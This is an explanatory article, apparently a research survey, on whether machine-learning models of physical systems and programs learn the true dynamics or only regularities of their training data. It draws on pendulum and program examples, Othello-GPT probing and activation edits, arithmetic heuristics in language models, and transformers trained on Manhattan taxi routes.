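# Whether learned models of programs and physical systems capture the underlying dynamics or only the input distribution

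## What it means to learn the dynamics rather than the data

Machine-learning models now forecast the weather, estimate the airflow around a wing, generate video and write computer programs. They learn from examples of how a system behaves, and that behavior follows rules, such as the laws of motion for air or the rules of a programming language for code. A model that predicts its examples well may have learned these rules, or only regularities that hold in the examples and fail elsewhere. The two outcomes can look the same on a test that resembles the training data, and researchers disagree about which one describes current models and what evidence would settle the question.

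### Systems, states and training data

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) describes a dynamical system as a set of possible states, a set of times and a law of evolution. The state is the information that, together with the law, determines what happens next. A pendulum's state is its position and velocity, since a pendulum at a given point could be moving either way. The law, or dynamics, takes the system from one state to the next. In physics it is usually a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where x is the state and f(x) is its rate of change. Quantities that stay fixed while the system runs, such as the pendulum's length, are parameters.

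A running program fits the same description. Its state consists of the current values of its variables and the next instruction to execute, and its dynamics are the execution rules of the language. Take a program that sets `total` to 0 and `i` to 1, then, while `i` is at most 3, adds `i` to `total` and adds 1 to `i`. After one pass through the loop, `total` is 1 and `i` is 2. After two passes they are 3 and 3, and after three they are 6 and 4, so the loop stops. Anyone who knows the execution rules can continue from any of these states without having seen the program before. A program's semantics is what the program does when it runs, and a small change to the text can change that behavior greatly. For example, replacing "at most 3" with "less than 3" lowers the final `total` from 6 to 3.

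Training data never contain every state of a system or every program in a language. The input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in the training data, and it is zero for kinds that don't occur.

Density matters because of how training works. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train weather models. A neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and estimates the state about 6 to 24 hours later. Training compares these estimates with about 40 years of records and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average error. For a longer forecast, the network's output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. Language models that write code are trained similarly on text, to predict the next word or fragment of a word.

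Training reduces a weighted average of the model's error, the sum of p(x) × error(x) over all inputs x, where p(x) is the input density. Where the density is zero, an error of any size adds nothing to the sum, so the data do not constrain the model's outputs there. Those outputs depend on the model's inductive bias, which is how it tends to generalize to cases the data do not settle.

### Two laws that agree on the data

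The state of a pendulum is its angle θ from the vertical and the speed at which that angle changes. For a weight on a light rigid rod of length ℓ, without friction, the dynamics are

θ″ = −(g/ℓ) sin θ,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g the strength of gravity. For small angles in radians sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so a simpler linear law, θ″ = −(g/ℓ) θ, does almost as well.

Suppose a learner sees only swings of up to 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, θ is 0.1745 and sin θ is 0.1736, so the linear law overstates the restoring torque (the turning force that pulls the weight back) by about 0.5%. A modest number of noisy measurements could not distinguish the two laws. At 90 degrees, θ is 1.571 and sin θ is 1, so the linear law overstates the torque by 57%. The linear law also predicts that a pendulum always swings back, however hard it is pushed, whereas a real pendulum pushed hard enough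 goes over the top and keeps rotating.

The same thing can happen with programs, but more abruptly. Suppose one program computes `n*n` and another computes `n*n mod 100`, the remainder when the square is divided by 100. For whole numbers n from 0 to 9, both return n squared. At n = 10, the first returns 100 and the second returns 0. Better instruments would eventually distinguish the two pendulum laws even at 10 degrees, but no number of runs on the inputs 0 to 9 will distinguish the two programs, because they agree exactly on those inputs.

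A rule is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate. The squares of 0 through 9 identify `n*n` only if we also assume that the program performs a single multiplication of n by itself, and that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the outputs. A learner could also store the ten answers in a table without having any rule for squaring. Such a table is a simple heuristic, a rule that predicts part of the data correctly without following the dynamics. For software, the practical worry is that a program can pass its tests and still violate its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. If the specification is "return the square of n for every whole number n", then `n*n mod 100` passes all ten tests but violates it at n = 10, where it returns 0.

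### Ways of leaving the training distribution

Inputs are out-of-distribution when the training distribution makes them very rare or impossible. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and reward, points out that this label does not specify which part of the situation changed. For a system with states and dynamics, there are at least six possibilities.

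| What changes | Pendulum, after training on small swings | Program, after training on short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Release from 40 degrees | A much larger input number |
| Parameter value | A longer rod | `mod 1000` in place of `mod 100` |
| Regime | Enough speed to go over the top | An input that triggers an error-handling branch absent from the training runs |
| Horizon | A thousand swings ahead instead of ten | Ten thousand passes through a loop instead of ten |
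| Intervention | Somebody catches the weight in mid-swing | A debugger overwrites a variable during the run |
| Rules | The pendulum hangs in water, which adds drag | A language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0 |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others, as the linear pendulum law shows. The law stays accurate for a longer rod because it contains ℓ in the right place, but it fails badly when the pendulum starts at 90 degrees. Its error also builds up over a long horizon. For swings of 10 degrees, its period is about 0.2% too short, which puts the prediction half a cycle out after roughly 260 full swings.

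Many real systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour, called an attractor. The set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. For example, Göring and colleagues describe a model neuron that comes to rest from some starting states and fires repeatedly from others. They report that current methods for learning dynamics from recordings can extend a system's behaviour past the recorded time and can handle starting states close to the recorded ones, but that their ability to handle regions of state space the recordings never entered is either missing or untested. Step-by-step comparison is also a poor test of long predictions in chaotic systems, because a tiny error in the starting state soon makes even a perfect model diverge from the real system. Göring and colleagues therefore compare long-run statistics, such as the share of time the system spends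 in each region.

Interventions are hard for a different reason, which is that they can change the mechanism that produced the data. The essay *Gears vs Behavior* imagines a contest to predict how a wheel turns from how somebody turns a crank connected to it through a closed gearbox. The winning model is extremely accurate but contains nothing that corresponds to gears. It may fail when a motor turns the crank faster than any hand did, and it cannot predict what happens when somebody throws a previously untouched switch that disconnects the gears, however many recordings were made with the switch in its original position.

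An input can also be new without being outside the training distribution. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, trained a network on 254,909 simulated flows around wing sections from one family of shapes. The network accurately predicted the flow around unseen shapes from that family. For shapes from a second family, over the same range of speeds and angles, its error in lift was about 0.9 times the average lift, barely better than always predicting zero lift.

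They then used fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a new, usually small dataset. With 1,000 examples from the second family, the fine-tuned network matched one trained from scratch on 3.25 times as many. The advantage was 2.58 times when the new simulations also modelled the transition from smooth to turbulent flow, which the original ones had not. At 5,000 examples, the advantage was larger with the transition than without it, so a change of physics does not always reduce the benefit more than a change of shape does.

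A claim that a model "extrapolates" means little unless it is clear how the test went beyond the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from a weather model's training data, and the model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed these cyclones from only one ocean region, the model showed some skill there, apparently carried over from other regions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the general point that an event without precedent in one place may have close precedents elsewhere in a global dataset.

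### Predicting, containing and using the state

Discussions of whether a model "understands" a system tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the model predicts well, that it represents the system's state internally, and that it uses that representation to make its predictions.

Prediction is the easiest to measure, by comparing outputs with data that the model did not train on. But accurate prediction does not establish that the model follows the dynamics. Kepler, for example, described the planets' orbits accurately without the law of force that Newton later supplied. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Physics-based simulations reproduce this butterfly effect, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found it missing from the accurate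 learned weather models they tested. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The backward network still made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network.

The same researchers compared published versions of one model, Pangu-Weather, with different time steps. Errors grew more like those in a physical simulation with 1-hour steps than with 24-hour steps, but the forecast stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The version that predicted better was therefore less faithful to the dynamics. Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns the net effect of those motions on large-scale weather without picking up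 the errors they cause. If that is right, the model has learned something real about the atmosphere at the scale of its data, but not the equations that govern it at finer scales. A claim that a model has learned the dynamics therefore needs to specify the level of detail.

The claim that a model contains the state is about its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers say a network has a world model if its activations represent the state and dynamics of the system that produced its data. They look for the state with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as a force or the value of a variable, from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in readable form. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too simple to find information that is present. *Probing Classifiers*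 (2021) discusses the opposite problem, that a probe that is too powerful may work out features the network never uses. For example, a probe that can multiply could compute the square of n from a network that stores only n.

A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses the information it contains. Activations may hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which no later step of the computation uses. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave language models a list of six names, each paired with a task, then some distracting text, and then asked for the task of one name. A program's variables pair names with values in much the same way. At the end of its training, a small open model, Pythia-1.4B, answered 272 of 400 such questions wrongly, but on 225 of those 272 a probe of its activations picked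 out the right task.

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers have to change the model's activations and watch its output. One method is to remove the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that erased grammatical information from a model's activations and measured the damage to its ordinary performance. The damage was not always large, even where a probe had read the information easily. Another method is steering, which pushes the activations towards a chosen value. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed them towards the task that the probe had read, Pythia-1.4B's accuracy over all questions rose from 32% to 75%, while a random push of the same size repaired few errors. The output can therefore respond to that information, but they acknowledge that the model may not use it in the same way without steering.

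Researchers hold three views on what a model learns by predicting data. The first is that a model that learns to predict varied data accurately enough ends up representing the process that generated the data, because nothing else predicts as well. The second is that models only fit regularities in their data, however accurate they become, and so fail where those regularities no longer hold. The third is that the outcome depends on the assumptions built into the learner and on how much of the system's behaviour the data cover, so the same method can recover the dynamics in one setting and miss them in another.

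## The view that accurate prediction produces a model of the mechanism

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time. In a conversation the day after GPT-4's release, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with many characters and a series of clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is that name. Knowing which words usually follow which helps little, because any character's name would fit the sentence. A system that regularly predicts the right name in unfamiliar novels must somehow combine the clues. Sutskever concluded that a network's understanding of a text grows as it gets better at predicting such words.

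He made the same claim about text in general. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a model can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) well only if it understands the reality that produced it. He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires finding what produces them. As one example, he said that networks trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look gradually enters what people write. Another example was an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the sentiment of the review, although the network was not trained to identify sentiment.

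### Why a rule is shorter than its outputs

An argument about compression underlies these examples. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because if it gives probability p to what actually comes next, a suitable code can record that event in about −log₂ p bits. An event given probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one given probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, so better predictions make a shorter record.

A table can record the squares of the whole numbers, starting from 0, using as many binary digits for each square as the largest one needs. The Python program `for n in range(10):print(n*n)` can also record them, in 29 characters, or 232 bits at 8 bits per character. Making the list longer requires changing only the `10`.

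| Number of answers | Table (bits) | Program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 232 |
| 24 | 240 | 232 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 248 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 272 |

For ten answers the table is shorter, so a learner biased toward short descriptions would memorize them. From 24 answers on, the program is shorter. A learner with room for 1,000 bits could not hold the table of 1,000 answers but could hold the program, which would also compute the next square. The count leaves out the size of Python, which is the same for a list of any length, so including it would only raise the number of answers needed for the program to be shorter.

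The ten squares fit both `n*n` and `n*n mod 100`, so they cannot determine which program is the true one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the same gap for the hidden variables that generate data. A preference for short programs is an added assumption, and it selects `n*n` because the rival, written `n*n%100` in Python, needs four more characters, or 32 more bits. If the longer program is the true one, this preference selects the wrong rule until the data include n = 10, because compression leads to the true rule only once the data have ruled out every shorter program.

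### Whether training finds the short rule

This argument's weak premise is that training finds the short rule. In a lecture transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever described the ideal compressor as one that finds the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever connected this ideal to real networks through gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. He argued that a large network can simulate small programs, so gradient descent is in effect a search over programs, and larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. He presented this as a way of thinking about the problem and conceded that "still lots of waving of hands is needed".

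Theorists have made part of the argument precise. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves that if a short program generated the data, the network with the shortest description that fits the data will generalize. The guarantee extends to networks with slightly longer descriptions, but the paper does not show that ordinary training finds any of these networks. One remedy would be to train for short descriptions directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that suitable training objectives exist for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Optimizing these objectives would achieve optimal compression, up to a constant, as resources grow, but doing so may be difficult.

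There is also direct evidence against the premise. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) started gradient descent from networks that already solved their task perfectly. Training moved them away from the perfect solution and made them worse under every objective tried, including the usual penalties on large parameters. If training favored the true rule, it should have kept these networks as they were or replaced them with something equally good. The paper suggests that when gradient descent does generalize well, it may do so because it stops short of fully minimizing the error. If so, a trained network's success is weak evidence that its training favored the shortest rule. The network could still have found the rule for some other reason, and finding out whether it did requires examining trained networks.

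### Othello-GPT and its board

The most closely studied example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out the current color of each disc requires tracking the color changes through the game.

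In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3 or E3. The network was not given the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

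Storing the training games could not explain this. The network has 25.3 million parameters, or about 810 million bits at 32 bits each. If a position offers eight legal moves on average, a random game of 60 moves takes about 180 bits to record, even with a code that only distinguishes between legal moves, and 20 million games take 3.6 billion bits. Li and colleagues also trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole move sequences, although some of the same boards could still have appeared in training through other sequences.

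They then trained probes to read the color or emptiness of each square from the network's activations. A small non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the network had random parameters. This baseline is needed because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) includes such checks in its definition of a world model, which requires that the representation not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Whether a square is occupied would therefore be a poor test, since it follows from a simple sum over the moves, and color is a better one because it depends on every later capture.

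The non-linear probe might still have computed part of the Othello board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) attributed these errors to the labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which switches every turn. A linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75.0% with "black", "white" and "empty".

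### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues gave it part of a game, chose one square and edited the activations until the probe read a different color there. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because later layers also drew on unedited activations and partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

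Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the linear probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, position reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
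| Change one disc, position unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change one disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are stronger evidence than the probes because they test a specific causal prediction. If the network calculates legal moves from its internal board, then changing one disc should change exactly the moves that depend on that disc, and it nearly always did. The unreachable positions are especially informative because no legal game contains them. The network could not have memorized their legal moves, so it had to apply something like the rules to a new board.

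The edits do not show that the network always works this way. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the full board and the correct moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network can use simpler calculations that do not need the whole board. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to combine a general method with shortcuts.

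### Reassessments since 2025

Later work has confirmed the internal board in more models but has also found limits to how the models use it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same two collections of games that Li and colleagues had used. After training on 2 million random games, the models predicted an illegal next move 7.6% to 16.6% of the time. With the full collection, the rate fell below 0.1% for every model. The compression argument predicts this pattern, because memorizing more games requires a longer description while the rule stays the same length. Yuan and Søgaard also searched for a linear map from one model's internal features to another's. The features matched closely, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy even when the search used no paired examples.

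The models predicted one move almost perfectly but were less accurate at predicting two in a row. With the full collection of random games, the two-move error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the models were applying the same one-move rule twice, it should have stayed below about 0.2%. The second move may depend on something the models learned less well, or the two-move task itself may be unfamiliar to them.

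Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for a representation of Othello's rules as well as the board. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only on the opponent's turn. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds from each other. But the total probability that the original network gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Earlier tests had missed this because they mostly scored the top predictions, which can be legal even when some probability goes to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations that separate legal from illegal moves, so their results do not show whether the network uses them.

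The way the model encodes the board somewhat supports the view. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found structure shared across squares and colors. This is closer to a compact description of the board than a separate, unrelated code for each color on each square, which would resemble a table.

The results depend heavily on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on expert games, using a set of about 140,000 split between training and testing. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe misread 9.4% of squares. A later study by Vafa and colleagues, described by Cao and colleagues, found that such a network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other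 legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The network trained on random games did much better. Later tests on new tasks also found only weak use of the board, a result that belongs with the dispute over orbit-predicting models.

### Theorems about agents that succeed in many situations

Othello is one small game. A more general case for the view rests on two theorems about agents (systems that choose actions). Both theorems use regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best possible one.

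Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the earlier theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It concerns an agent facing a decision problem in which some variables cause others and the agent's payoff depends on them. Interventions can change the process that generates the data, for example by altering how often some feature occurs. The main premise is that the agent keeps its regret below a fixed bound under a large set of these interventions. Anyone who observes the agent's choices under the interventions can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process. If the agent has zero regret, the reconstruction is exact.

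Watching only an agent's choices can reveal how strongly one event causes another. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, with a loss of 1 for carrying it and 4 for getting wet. Carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 1/4. Suppose also that rain falls only when there are clouds, and that we can produce clouds on any share of days and tell the agent that share. If an optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella once clouds appear on half of the days, then clouds must bring rain half of the time, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, its switching point is less exact, and we can conclude only that clouds bring rain between 45% and 55% of the time.

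*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that are given goals. The agent sees the full state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It receives a goal, such as bringing the environment into a certain state, and chooses actions to achieve it. The regret condition is that for every goal in a large set of simple ones, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is a fixed failure rate. An algorithm can then use the agent's choices to estimate the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

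The estimate again comes from choices between alternatives. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and an agent can aim for either at most k openings in 100 pulls or more than k. A capable agent picks the more likely outcome. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the lever opens the door about 70% of the time.

### The objection and the reply

The main objection is that these premises assume most of what is in dispute. Nobody doubts that a system that succeeds under many interventions, or at many goals, has learned a good deal about how its environment works. But neither theorem addresses whether low error on the training distribution leads to that kind of success in a passive predictor, such as a weather model trained on 40 years of records. The 2025 theorem also requires the agent to observe the full state, whereas Othello-GPT receives only moves and a language model receives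 only text.

An agent's behavior may also encode information that its activations do not represent. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains the information needed to simulate its environment. Their algorithm extracts this information by querying the agent with many goals. This does not show that the network contains a model and uses it, which is what the Othello edits tried to establish.

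Defenders of the view can reply that the premises are stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues report that their algorithms recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. The result therefore depends less on that assumption, but the agents were still acting on goals. A further reply, based on Sutskever's argument, is that language models learn from text by many people with different purposes and circumstances, so predicting all of it well is more like succeeding at many tasks than at one. He told Patel that a network could extrapolate to how a person who never existed would behave. This reply holds to the extent that the training text covers the relevant changes often enough for them to affect the average error.

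*World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a narrower version of the 2025 theorem for agents that do well on some goals and poorly on others. It groups the goals that depend on a particular transition, meaning an action that leads from one state to another. If the agent does well on those goals, its choices reveal the probability of that transition, however it performs on other goals. An agent may therefore have an accurate model of some parts of its environment and a poor model of others.

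The theorems also imply that if accurate dynamics cannot be recovered from an agent's choices, the agent must fall short of the regret condition on some goals. For instance, an agent that planned with the linear pendulum law could reach any goal that involved small swings. It would fail at keeping the weight rotating in one direction after a single push, because that law rules out such motion.

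## The view that models learn the regularities of their data and no more

The agents in those theorems must meet a much stricter standard than ordinary training sets for a predictor. Training scores a network on its outputs for the training inputs, regardless of how it computes them. A network that computes the laws of motion and one that applies a thousand rules of thumb get the same score if their outputs agree on the training data. On the second view, a low error is therefore evidence only about outputs on inputs of that kind. A learner will usually pick up whichever regularities reduce the error most easily, and these need not include the dynamics.

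### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with this layout. When position no longer predicted category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like.

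That rule fit the data. So did at least two others, since the pictures could be sorted by shape, position or number of white pixels. The pixel count worked because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Holding back a random part of the data for testing, the usual precaution in machine learning, cannot expose a shortcut because the held-back part contains the same coincidence.

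One real case from Geirhos and colleagues is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about large datasets in general. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a thousand times as many photographs of cows will mostly show grass too.

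These examples come from classifiers, which have to produce only one label per picture. A model that predicts the next state of a fluid, or every word of a text, has to get far more detail right, and a single cue like a metal token will help it little. But it could still succeed by using a very large number of cues.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such cues in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models problems like "226 − 68 =" in which each number was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. They swapped in activations from other problems and watched the answer change to find which neurons (individual units of the network) mattered. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons,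 were enough for correct answers.

One of these neurons becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely as the answer. These include the correct answer, 158, but also 163. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Rules like these can combine to produce an answer. If a second neuron favored results ending in 8 and a third favored results between 140 and 160, only 158 would get support from all three, although none of the neurons performs subtraction.

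Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable heuristic of this sort. When they silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorizing the answers or learning an algorithm. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the same mechanism already explained most correct answers at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic.

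Other work has found many heuristics in Othello-GPT, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes that network's world model as fragmented. When a player puts a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the color of the player who just moved. The rule ignores the colors already on B4 and C4, so it sometimes applies when no disc has been flipped, and later layers have to correct the result. The internal board that Li and colleagues edited can therefore be real even if the network computes it from hundreds of local rules that are sometimes wrong.

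This does not obviously count against an algorithm. The adding circuit in a computer also consists of simple gates, none of which adds. It is an adder because a short recipe specifies all the gates and together they give the right answer for every input. Llama3-8B, however, got some problems wrong. Those problems had more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but the heuristics' combined effect in favour of the correct answer was weaker.

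*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models use something closer to an algorithm, representing numbers partly as positions on circles and adding by combining rotations. On a dial with ten positions, for instance, moving 7 places on from 6 leads to 3, the last digit of 13. Both studies examined GPT-J, so the disagreement isn't simply due to different models. Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular features as one part of a larger mixture. The two descriptions may also overlap, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 3 could be part of a circular representation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence on both sides and tries to connect the two accounts.

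*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) identifies a heuristic that predicts errors more precisely. Models write numbers from left to right, but carrying runs from right to left. The study found that models handle carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 256 + 147, the tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units are two places from the first digit, so a model that looks one place ahead cannot determine whether that digit is 3 or 4. With random digits, this happens in 10% of sums of two three-digit numbers, 20% of sums of three and 30% of sums of four. A model that had learned the real algorithm would not show this pattern of errors. The study reports that the heuristic limits all the tested models when they add several numbers, regardless of how they divide numbers into tokens.

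All of this evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier that answered without intermediate steps. A model that writes out the carries or calls a calculator uses a different procedure.

### A street map from taxi rides

The leading early case for this view directly concerns states and transitions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists that gave the starting point, the destination and then directions such as "north" or "southwest". The true system is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on three versions of the rides: shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks.

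The networks did very well on ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can do well on a test of single moves while capturing almost none of the underlying system. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which any column is legal until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also prove that a model has recovered the whole system if its next moves are exactly right in every state. A model that is almost always right may not have done so, because two different states may allow the same moves for many turns before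 their legal moves differ.

They therefore tested longer continuations. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. They are in the same state, so every route open to one is open to the other. A network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The test checks whether the continuations it accepts after the first ride are also accepted after the second. A perfect map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50, the shortest-route network 0.10 and the network with simulated traffic 0.05. Another test checks whether the network distinguishes rides that end in different states. The random-walk network passed it almost perfectly, while the other two did badly.

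Next, they drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations and fitted streets to them, using real streets wherever possible. The resulting map included streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a check, they drew a second map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

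The researchers tested how this could matter in practice by forcing detours. At each turn, with a set probability from 1% to 75%, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. The shortest-route network completed 99% of its rides correctly without detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of turns and 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network was much less affected, but its success rate still fell to 51% when they replaced 75% of turns.

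### A faithful map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, changed what this case shows by finding an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, and the network then chose the turn that led from there to the destination. This worked on at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The map also included the streets. When they inserted an intersection into the activations and supplied a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

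Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the network losing track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so their signals overlap. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens sharply when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. The network may then output a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Such states make up 0.1% of those seen in training but 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test. Strengthening the signal for the true position or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

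They also re-examined the same-state test. In all 146 pairs of rides they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations represented the correct shared intersection. When they kept the rides the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Failing this test therefore does not establish that the network represents one intersection as two, since the error may arise only later in the route.

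This means that a tangled internal map can't be inferred from a tangled implied one, at least for the random-walk network, which had done best in the original tests. The shortest-route network scored far worse on both the same-state test and its companion, and may well have a poorer map. Beckmann and colleagues' account also does not refute all of the second view, because the random-walk network gave bad directions in situations that were very rare in training, even though it had the right map.

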